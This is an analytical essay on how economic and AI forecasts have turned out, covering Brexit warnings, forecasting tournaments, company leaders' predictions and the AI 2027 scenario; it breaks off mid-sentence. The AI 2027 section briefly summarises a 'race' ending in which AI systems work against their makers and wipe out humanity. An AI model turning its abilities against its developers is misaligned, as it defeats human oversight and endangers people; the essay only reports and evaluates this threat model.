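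The problem seems to depend on how far ahead economists look. Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that forecasters' stated uncertainty matched the size of their errors for forecasts up to a year ahead, but not for longer ones. This fits the Canadian intelligence forecasts, which nearly all covered less than a year and were, if anything, too cautious. The finding is a reason to doubt confident warnings that look five or ten years ahead.

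### The Treasury's warning about leaving the EU

In May 2016, a month before Britain's referendum on European Union membership, HM Treasury (2016) published an analysis of what would happen in the two years after a vote to leave. It described two scenarios, a "shock" and a "severe shock", without assigning a probability to either.

The analysts used a model of the world economy to combine three assumed effects. First, businesses would start cutting investment and jobs immediately because they expected less trade in future. Second, uncertainty would rise by one standard deviation in the shock scenario, to just below its peak in the recession of the early 1990s, and by 1.5 standard deviations in the severe one. The analysts used more than 25 years of data to estimate how uncertainty affects the economy. Third, lenders and investors would demand higher returns, which would add 1.3 percentage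 points to companies' borrowing rates in the shock scenario.

The last column of the table shows what happened. *The Economic Impact of Brexit* (Bloom, Bunn and colleagues, 2025) cites the estimate of lost output from a study by Born and colleagues.

| | Shock | Severe shock | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output after two years, compared with staying | −3.6% | −6.0% | −1.7% to −2.5% by 2018 |
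| Recession | Four quarters | Four quarters | None |
| Unemployment, compared with staying | +520,000 | +820,000 | Unemployment fell |
| Value of the pound | −12% | −15% | Fell sharply |

The forecast of lost output was too high but not absurd, since the estimated loss was between about half and 70% of the figure in the milder scenario. The unemployment forecast was much less accurate. Unemployment has averaged little more than 4% since 2016, according to Jessop in *What the NBER gets wrong on the 'Economic Impact of Brexit'*. The shock scenario added 1.6 percentage points to the rate, so it could have been right only if unemployment would have been around 2.5% after a vote to remain, which is hard to believe.

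The prediction of a recession attracted the most attention and was the least robust. In the shock scenario, output shrank by 0.1% in each of four quarters and then grew by 0.2% in each of the next four, so the economy ended the two years slightly larger than it began. The economist Andrew Lilico pointed out in the Spectator at the time that if output had instead fallen by 0.2%, stayed flat, fallen by 0.2% and stayed flat again, the loss would have been the same but there would have been no recession.

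Even a loss two-thirds as large as the Treasury predicted, roughly the top of Born and colleagues' range, would not have meant a recession. Before the vote, the official forecast was for growth of 0.5% or 0.6% a quarter. Scaling the Treasury's quarterly losses down by a third keeps growth above zero in every quarter.

The government presented a recession as almost certain if Britain left the EU. Its press release was headlined *Britain to enter recession with 500,000 UK jobs lost*. In a letter to The Times, quoted by The Independent, 196 economists wrote that leaving would have "significant long-term costs" and carried "a sizeable risk of a short-term shock to confidence". Their wording was too vague to score properly, but it matched the events of the next two years much better than the government's forecast did.

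The Treasury also misjudged the range of possible outcomes, and what happened was milder than either of its scenarios. It had described many of the assumptions in its milder scenario as cautious and listed several ways events could turn out worse than in the severe one. Charles Bean, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England who reviewed the work, called the results "reasonable estimates of the likely size" of the short-term effect. When a government publishes two bad scenarios and no mild one, it gives readers the impression that the outcome must fall between them.

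Policy explains some of the gap. The Treasury assumed that the Bank of England would leave interest rates unchanged, and said that a different assumption could make the fall in output worse. The Bank instead cut rates after the vote, which would have helped output. But the main error seems to have been about timing. Britain's trading terms with the EU did not change until January 2021, and exporters may have gained from the cheaper pound in the meantime. Businesses reduced their investment gradually.

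### The estimated loss after ten years

A month before its short-term analysis, the Treasury had published estimates of the loss of output 15 years after a vote to leave. Its central estimates were 3.8% if Britain stayed in the single market through the European Economic Area, 6.2% if it negotiated a trade deal, and 7.5% if it traded on World Trade Organization terms. The middle estimate was equivalent to £4,300 a year per household, though The Independent reported it as £4,300 per head. Britain left the single market with a deal that avoided tariffs, so the 6.2% estimate is the fairest one to check.

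Bloom and colleagues estimate that by 2025 Brexit had reduced output by 6–8%. They compare this with long-run forecasts that the IMF collected in 2016, which predicted an average loss of about 4%. That average was close to their estimate of 4–6% for 2021 but too low for 2025. They suggest that the forecasters did not expect leaving to take so long and did not allow for the cost of the uncertainty.

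On these figures, the Treasury overestimated the damage after two years but may have underestimated the damage after ten. By 2018 the public could easily see that there had been no recession, but not that the economy was slightly smaller than it would have been after a vote to remain. Campaigners for leaving had called the warnings "Project Fear", and the lack of a recession seemed to prove them right. The long-run estimates were easy to dismiss too, because they came from the same department under the same chancellor, even though they depended on effects on trade and productivity that had barely begun.

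### The dispute over the later estimates

Economists will never be able to call the long-run forecasts simply right or wrong, because that requires estimating how Britain would have fared inside the EU. Bloom and colleagues estimated this in two ways. First, they compared Britain's growth in output per person with that of 33 other countries. Britain fell behind by 6–10%, depending on how they weighted the countries, with an average of 8%. Second, they used surveys and accounts from about 7,000 British firms to test whether those with closer ties to the EU, through trade, staff, regulation or ownership, slowed more after the vote. This gave a loss of about 6%.

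The economist Jessop thinks the 8% figure is almost entirely wrong and argues that it fails a basic plausibility test. Britain's economy has grown by about 12% since 2016, and another 8% would have made it the fastest-growing large rich economy apart from the United States. One of Bloom and colleagues' comparisons gives the United States a weight of 61%, followed by Estonia and Greece, and includes neither Germany nor France. America had cheap energy, a large fiscal stimulus and an AI boom, none of which was related to Brexit. Jessop finds that Britain did slightly worse than France and slightly better than Germany in output per person.

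This is a serious objection to the 8% figure, but it's less damaging to the overall finding. The weighting that favours large nearby economies still gives a loss of about 6%, and Brexit may have hurt those economies too. The estimate from individual firms doesn't depend on other countries, but it has its own weaknesses. The firms with the closest EU ties had been growing unusually fast before 2016, and some might have slowed anyway. Bloom and colleagues also found no significant effect on these firms' sales growth, though they found effects on investment, employment and one measure of productivity. A newer version of their paper narrows the estimated loss of investment from 12–18% to 12–13% but keeps the estimate for output at 6–8%.

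The Office for Budget Responsibility, the government's independent forecaster, estimates the damage from Brexit at 4% (China Daily, 2025). Jessop considers even this too pessimistic, because Britain's trade in services has done well, but he also writes that it would be odd to insist Brexit had no negative effects. The long-run prediction that Brexit would do harm has therefore held up well, though the size of the harm is still disputed. Readers who already distrust economists can also reasonably object that economists are the ones judging the results.

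### What a record of ordinary forecasts can show

Economic forecasters, like intelligence analysts, can be accurate on average and still miss the most important events. In forecasts made in April for the following year, private forecasters correctly predicted whether output would fall in 88% of cases but missed 97% of the recessions. Their average accuracy is an even poorer guide to how well they would predict an event that has never happened.

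The Treasury's forecast depended heavily on how large a shock a vote to leave the EU would cause. Its analysts could estimate from past data how the economy responds to a rise in uncertainty, but they had to choose the size of the rise by analogy with earlier recessions. The National Audit Office's *HM Treasury's economic analysis in the lead up to the referendum*, a review of how the Treasury produced its figures, notes that leaving had no precedent and that any estimate would be highly uncertain. Even a perfect record of forecasting the next year's growth would not have shown that the Treasury had chosen the right size of shock.

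A record of short-term forecasts can help check the separate steps of an unprecedented warning. The Treasury expected a vote for Brexit to weaken the pound and raise uncertainty. The pound did fall, and in Bloom and colleagues' survey, just under 40% of firms named Brexit as one of their top three sources of uncertainty after the vote, rising to about 55% in early 2019. The Treasury also expected firms and households to cut spending at once, but they did not. Someone who had scored these steps separately in 2017 would have had good reason to doubt the Treasury's timing, but much less reason to conclude that leaving would cost nothing.

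## How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Most forecasts of AI progress used to be about human-level machines decades away, so they could not be checked for a long time. In recent years, researchers have collected forecasts that can be checked sooner, such as those of test scores and revenues. Most forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, but the heads of AI companies tended to name dates that were too early.

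### A famous result that rested on a mistake

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. They reported that experts contradicted one another and made predictions indistinguishable from those of non-experts, and that both groups most often put AI 15 to 25 years away. A minister could reasonably conclude from this that AI researchers know no more than anyone else about when AI will arrive.

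But the comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake, as Armstrong and Sotala now accept. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the database they used never divided people into experts and non-experts. They seem to have misread a column about how each person arrived at a prediction, in which "expert authority" was one of eight options. As a result, some people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were counted as both.

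Armstrong then compared the predictions across four groups. Among people working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), 54% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead and 8% were for more than 75 years. The figures were 27% and 23% for other AI researchers, and 13% and 50% for people who were neither researchers nor futurists. AGI researchers were therefore more optimistic about the speed of progress, though this doesn't show that they were more accurate. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* suggests that optimists are more likely to become experts, and that publishers prefer optimistic predictions.

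A 2016 survey allowed a better test, because 352 AI scientists gave dates for 32 specific milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* later reviewed their answers and judged them "just right" overall. By then, ChatGPT was writing high school essays, but AI still couldn't fold laundry or beat people at the video game Angry Birds. The habit of underestimating AI therefore seems fairly recent.

### The 2022 tournament

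In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics answered 172 questions and tried to change one another's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions to resolve. Four were about how well AI would do on tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions on many subjects), QuALITY (reading comprehension) and the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened.

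| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Treating each row as a yes-or-no forecast gives an average Brier score of 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts. Both are far worse than the 0.25 baseline, but the four mistakes were not independent, because better language models led to all four results.

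The experts may have forecast AI progress better than the superforecasters mainly because they were more optimistic about technology. They were also more optimistic about green hydrogen, and that made them less accurate. Their median forecast for its cost in 2024 was $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the experts' error was again larger. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than a sample of the educated public.

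Individual forecasters did not beat two very simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The algorithms did well partly because many questions were about improbable events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the algorithm that extended the trend.

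Assuming no change would have produced very poor forecasts of AI test scores, even though it worked well across the whole tournament. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on geopolitical questions, where dramatic events usually don't happen. That experience probably misled them about a technology that was changing quickly.

### Whether good forecasters agree about catastrophe

The tournament's most accurate short-run forecasters did not have distinctive views about long-run dangers to humanity. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of the various risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

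A good short-run forecasting record is little reason to believe either a warner's alarm or a superforecaster's reassurance, because the most accurate forecasters were neither unusually worried about AI nor unusually relaxed about it. For readers of alarm-style scenarios, this matters more than who foresaw the Olympiad gold. Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction in time to use the result, so a minister might otherwise rely on whoever has been right about smaller things.

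The tournament may have failed to detect a link that exists. Only 38 questions had resolved, and participants' scores were close together, which makes it hard to tell good forecasters from lucky ones. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability of that at 1% and experts at 9%.

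### Forecasters who expected rapid progress

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports the results of a survey run by AI Digest, a website that explains AI to the public. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people answered, most of whom had found the survey through social media or AI Digest's newsletter. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

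The research group Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the best scores at the end of 2025. The starting scores below include those of o3, a model OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

| Test | Starting score | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
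| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The forecasts missed by an average of about 10 percentage points, while a forecast of no change would have missed by about 30. Respondents also predicted a score of 1.1 on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, and the result was 1.13. The FrontierMath forecast is a little less impressive than it looks, because o3 raised the best score from 2% to 24% during the survey, and later respondents could take that into account.

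The forecasts were least accurate on Cybench. Some respondents underestimated the published score partly because they thought companies would be reluctant to report high scores, since a model that is good at hacking invites scrutiny.

Most of these people were worried about AI and also forecast its test scores well. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* calls it naive to conclude that they should therefore be trusted about what comes next. Epoch AI found that respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 had forecast the test scores about as well as those who expected it sooner. As in the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy did not show whose long-run view was right.

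The same forecasters did less well on questions about the wider world. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cybersecurity risk from low to medium, 65% that it would do the same for models acting autonomously, and 30% that it would raise chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high. All three ratings rose, so the forecasters' average Brier score was 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. These ratings are a company's judgement of what its models could do, not a count of attacks.

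Even people who were unusually alarmed about AI underestimated how fast its sales would grow. The respondents' median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the figure reached $30.4 billion. They also overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did.

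### Forecasts overtaken within months

LEAP, a monthly panel of experts and superforecasters, has had trouble forecasting the pace of AI progress. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best system would score 14% in 2026 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% shortly after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. That matched the 2030 forecast about five years early, although a reader pointed out that the model had solved five of 15 problems, so one lucky answer was worth almost seven percentage points.

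In April 2026 LEAP asked experts to forecast AI time horizons, which measure the length of software tasks AI can complete by the time a human expert would need. At the time, the best system could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours 80% of the time. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR, the research organisation that runs the test, published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

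Extending the trend would not have prevented all such mistakes, because the trend got steeper. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, describes a January forecast of how long a task AI would be able to complete half the time by the end of 2026. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, and Cotra raised this to 24 in case progress had sped up. By early March, the best model was already at about 12 hours, up from five. The 12-hour estimate was very rough (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours) because the test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

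Cotra had also chosen ten tasks for AI to achieve in 2026, giving five of them about an 80% chance and five harder ones about 20%. Those probabilities imply about five successes by the end of the year. In August, Cotra scored the tasks on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) and judged that AI had clearly managed two, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at that year's Olympiad. It had probably also made a passable visual novel, and had arguably done mathematics worthy of a top journal. It was far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests, and it was unclear whether it could manage a child's birthday party. Cotra had picked tasks that were easy to specify, which favours AI.

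LEAP's long-range forecasts remain much more cautious than those of AI company leaders. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

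The date of 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. With that included, the experts' answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and don't reach 50% until the late 2050s. An earlier survey of superforecasters gave a median of 2081, according to a reader's comment on *The case for AGI by 2030*. The definitions of AGI may differ, but superforecasters seem to have become much less sceptical.

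### The mathematics problem expected to last until 2054

The largest known forecasting error by AI researchers was about mathematics. In December 2024, a survey asked over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences when AI would solve a famous unsolved mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Their median answer was about 2054 (Benjamin Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). That is later than the 2047 median for human-level AI in a 2023 survey of researchers quoted by Sarma and colleagues, who note that answers to such surveys change substantially with the wording of the question.

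In September 2026 an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which had been open for roughly 90 years. It proved that the equations for how fluids flow can "blow up" (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) includes a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams reports that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude followed in November, in 17 million lines of Lean.

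A median of 2054 allows for some chance of an earlier solution, but not much. If researchers had thought a solution equally likely in each year, their median would imply less than a 5% chance by the end of 2026. Todd had given a 7% chance by December 2027, and calls this "woefully off". (If the Clay institute's two-year rule applies to that forecast, as it does to Mayland's, it may still score very well.)

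A few people expected progress too soon. *2025 in AI predictions*, a list of graded predictions, records that Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. None did, giving his forecast a Brier score of 0.36, but AI solved one of the problems less than nine months after the deadline. The researchers' median forecast was off by 28 years, so a policymaker would have been much better prepared by planning around McLau's date.

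### Company leaders and their deadlines

In March 2025 Dario Amodei forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as a miss. The forecast had a number and a date, but it was hard to score because Amodei might have meant code at Anthropic, at technology companies or in the whole world, and AI could reach 90% at one company long before it did so everywhere. The result also depends on whether the figure includes code that a programmer later throws away.

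The same site lists Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 as a miss, along with Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce that year. By September 2026 it had settled only five forecasts, and one of them, the Olympiad gold, had come true. Because the site chooses "the loudest public predictions", this 20% hit rate is weak evidence of how often company leaders are right in general.

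Todd compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders had been only a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

Todd and the ledger can both be right, because the ledger counts a forecast as a miss whether the event comes three months late or never, while Todd considers how late it was. Todd's approach is more useful for most policy, since a government that has new rules ready a year early loses little. But Todd based the rule on the same 18 months it describes, when AI progressed unusually fast, so the rule still needs testing on forecasts that haven't yet resolved. Todd also had some stake in the result, having argued in 2025 that there was a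 significant chance of AGI by 2030, though the article reports Todd's own misses in detail.

It is also unclear how to apply the rule to longer forecasts. In March 2025, Anthropic forecast "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, about two years ahead. It should arrive by early 2028 if company leaders are typically up to a year late, but it might not arrive until 2031 if things take up to three times as long as they say. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* was sceptical of the original date. Anthropic's forecast can at least be checked, though, and its sceptic at Redwood knew of no other AI company with an official forecast for AGI.

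Other forecasts are for later dates. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that Altman expected AGI "probably" before the end of President Trump's term, and that Musk was "100%" sure AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030. If AI doesn't do so by then, Musk's forecast will get a Brier score of 1, the worst possible.

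Some forecasters also keep postponing their predicted dates. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* noted that Amodei had described something much like AGI as two to three years away, and was still saying two to three years about 20 months later. The commenter added that Musk promised fully self-driving cars within about a year almost every year from 2015 to 2025. Someone who keeps renewing a prediction may eventually be right, so a fair record has to include every date they gave.

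### Benchmarks are not harms

Most forecasts that have resolved were about benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI can do. An alarm-style scenario also depends on AI working outside the test, on someone using it harmfully or losing control of it, and on defences failing. Sceptics can therefore accept that forecasters underestimated AI's test scores and still doubt the scenario.

Even test scores are an uncertain guide to how well AI does ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data on how AI performs in real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. At the OpenAI ratio, a model whose test scores suggest it can handle a 33-hour task could reliably do only about an hour of OpenAI's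 real work. Naam adds that the gap is growing. A likely reason, given by Epoch AI, is that test tasks are "clean", with clear feedback and little going on in parallel, while real research involves millions of lines of code.

Judging by revenue, AI is nonetheless becoming useful quickly. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and Todd notes that they had passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. But most also expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right.

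The record therefore gives policymakers good reason to distrust anyone who dismisses a scenario only on the grounds that AI won't be capable enough for decades. It is much weaker evidence about whether the harm would follow. For example, a score of 82% on Cybench shows that AI can find and exploit weaknesses in a hacking competition, but not how many criminals will use that ability or how much damage they will do. Companies can also use the same ability to find weaknesses in their own systems before criminals do.

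## How AI 2027 and similar detailed scenarios have turned out

A detailed scenario connects forecasts of AI capabilities with the harm that might follow. The best-known example, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), describes month by month how a company might build AI far beyond human ability by the end of 2027. The early parts of the story were fairly accurate, although real progress was at first slower than in the story. The catastrophe comes in 2027 or later, so nobody can score that part yet.

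### The story and its readers

AI 2027 has five authors, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting programme. Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrote the team's material to make it more engaging. The team wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They drew on extrapolated trends, about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people.

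In AI 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain focuses on AI that can speed up AI research. In March 2027 it develops a "superhuman coder", which can do any coding task its best engineers can, but faster and more cheaply. Research accelerates, and superintelligence arrives by the end of the year. The scenario has two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain continues despite signs that its AI is working against it, and AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, it goes back to systems that people can monitor, and humanity survives. The authors wrote the race ending first, then added the other because they wanted a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

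Kokotajlo and colleagues say that AI 2027 is not a recommendation and that their goal is predictive accuracy. But they also hoped it would start a conversation about how to steer towards a better future, and in June 2025 their organisation, the AI Futures Project, published a post called *What you can do about AI 2027*. It is therefore reasonable to treat the scenario as an alarm.

*AI 2027* tells a specific story that its authors never thought was likely. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that AI systems would develop the particular goals they have in the story. Many other things would also have to happen for the full story to come true, so its probability must be lower.

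AI 2027 reached a large audience. Its authors reported almost a million visitors to the website within a few weeks. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) quotes that figure and suggests that the story spread because it combined good fiction with research that looked rigorous. In May 2025 the US vice president, JD Vance, told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read AI 2027. Kokotajlo, one of its authors, could also point to a scenario he published in 2021, which got many things wrong but correctly predicted sweeping export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million.

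### How fast events moved compared with the story

The authors grade AI 2027 with a pace multiplier, which is the speed of actual progress divided by the speed in the story. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 came out. In the story, the leading company reaches $500 billion about two months later, in June 2025. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, so the multiplier is two divided by six, or roughly 0.33.

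The results below come from AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), published in February.

| Measure | In the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over the nearest American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

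The clearest miss was the coding score. The scenario predicted a rise of 13 percentage points, from 72% to 85%, but the score rose by only 2.5 points, to 74.5%. At the end of the year, the best score was still about 81%.

AI's contribution to research speed was also behind the forecast, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of its starting level. A randomised trial by METR had found that experienced programmers took longer on their tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. The authors' new estimate for the end of 2025 was therefore about the same as their old one for the start of the scenario.

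Overall, they put progress on quantitative measures at about 65% of the pace in AI 2027. This figure is an average across categories, such as revenue and computing power. Averaging the 15 individual predictions would have given 75%, but seven of those were about computing power, which they thought deserved less weight. Choosing the lower figure is some evidence that they weren't simply looking for the best grade.

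AI 2027's authors judged most of its qualitative predictions to be on pace. For example, the scenario predicted that companies would advertise AI agents as personal assistants that could order a burrito, but that few people would use them. In July 2025 OpenAI promoted its new agent with an animation of it booking a trip, and the agent struggled to find users. Other predictions were so easy that they are weak evidence of forecasting skill. The authors admit that their description of how companies train AI to follow a written specification was already true when they published it.

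The AI 2027 story runs for 33 months, from April 2025 to the end of 2027. At 65% of that pace, it would take about 51 months (33 ÷ 0.65) and end in mid-2029. In July 2026 the authors raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%, which gives 44 months and an ending around December 2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70–90%, or roughly 47 to 37 months.

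This arithmetic assumes that the ratio stays the same, which is doubtful because events in the scenario speed up once AI takes over coding. In February the authors also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so they moved the final stage, from automated coding to superintelligence, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

### Who marks the predictions

The rise from 65% to 70–90% may partly reflect a change in which predictions were counted, rather than events catching up with the scenario. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, which had been among the least accurate. Dropping them makes sense for estimating the current pace, but an assessment of the scenario's reliability should include them.

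The largest error in the August grading was about public opinion, since a survey showed no rise in how important people thought AI was. The authors replied that AI seemed much more prominent than a year before, and wondered whether they had picked the wrong measure. In the comments, one of them suggested that they might have left this category out, because public awareness doesn't affect how fast AI improves. That is a fair reason to ignore it when judging the scenario's dates, but the scenario's outcome also depends on what governments do, and the public's attitude affects how they respond.

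They also marked down the section on China. In the story, the Chinese government has recognized the importance of AI and merged the country's leading projects by mid-2026, but the authors had seen no sign of this. They thought the story was about right in putting Chinese models roughly six months behind.

Outside reviews have not always been stricter. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) put progress only about one month behind the scenario and judged that every prediction for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September. That judgment is hard to reconcile with a coding score that was still below the predicted 85% in December.

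An independent tracker follows 53 of AI 2027's predictions. By spring 2026, it listed 14 as confirmed, three as ahead of schedule, ten as on track and four as behind. The other 22 were either just emerging or not yet testable. The tracker's creator emphasises that 27 of the 53, or 51%, were on track or better, but "on track" is a judgement about something that hasn't happened yet. Of the 21 predictions with a firmer result, 17 were confirmed or ahead of schedule, though some of those were probably easy to get right.

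In *Situational Awareness*, an essay published in June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and predicted that the US government would start a formal AGI project. A scorecard published two years later divided the essay into eight major predictions. It rated three as on track: AI's ability at office work, the growth of computing power and algorithms, and the scale of investment, which had exceeded expectations. It rated two more, including AGI by 2027, as still open and another two as too early to grade.

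The one clear miss was the prediction that freely downloadable models would fade away while secret algorithms gave America a lasting lead. By mid-2026 the best open models were only about three to six months behind, by the scorecard's estimate. The essay's advice to lock down the laboratories depended heavily on that prediction, so the miss matters more for policy than a tally of three to one suggests. A defender could reply that the very best models are still proprietary. The scorecard addresses this kind of argument by grading each prediction as a careful reader in 2024 would have understood it, and by listing what evidence would change each grade.

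Almost everyone who grades these scenarios has some stake in the result. AI 2027 aims to persuade governments to act, and the tracker's creator hopes to instil a sense of urgency. Self-grading is still useful when the graders publish the individual predictions, as they do here, because a sceptic can recalculate the score.

A larger problem is that accurate early predictions don't show that the catastrophe will follow, since someone who expects engineers to keep powerful AI safe could have predicted the same revenue and coding scores for 2025. The tracker's creator notes that some dangerous abilities arrived early. Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown software flaws on its own, which the story places in early 2027. But this shows only that AI could do harm, while AI 2027 mainly warns about AI systems that use their abilities against the people who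 made them.

### What the year in the title did

When AI 2027 came out, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI (the mode), but their medians were later. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the remaining 45% spread over later years or never. The mode is then 2027, but the median falls in 2029, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 is only 30%.

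In August 2026, Lifland's median forecast for the arrival of an "automated coder" was January 2030. An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human programmers than give it up. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would arrive before June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. AI forecasts are usually lopsided like this because AGI can't arrive before now but could take many decades.

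Few readers are likely to work this out from a title that names a single year. Kokotajlo and colleagues expressed uncertainty in the original text, but they did not add a note explaining the difference between their mode and their medians until November 2025, more than seven months after publication. By then their medians had moved further into the future. The table also shows their later changes, taken from *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026), *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) and the August update. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

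| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

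The AI Futures Project accuses several news outlets of misreporting its move to later dates. *The Guardian* ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and *Inc* reported that an expert who had predicted the end of humanity in 2027 was changing his timeline. According to the project, some articles implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Some also compared the old mode, 2027, with a new median, the end of 2030, which made the delay look like three or four years when Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half. The authors accept part of the blame because they had not displayed their old medians or their new mode very prominently.

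The press paid attention when the authors moved their forecasts later, but in April they moved their median dates for an automated coder about a year and a half earlier because AI's coding ability had improved faster than they expected. Officials remained interested in their work after these changes, and in September 2026 a member of the AI Futures Project testified to the Senate subcommittee that covers disaster management.

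### The model behind the dates

The authors published a statistical model in support of the scenario, and its most detailed critic was titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name. One part of the model extrapolates AI time horizons, the length of the tasks AI can complete. It starts with 15-minute tasks in early 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. In one version, which the authors gave about a 40–45% weight, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings is then

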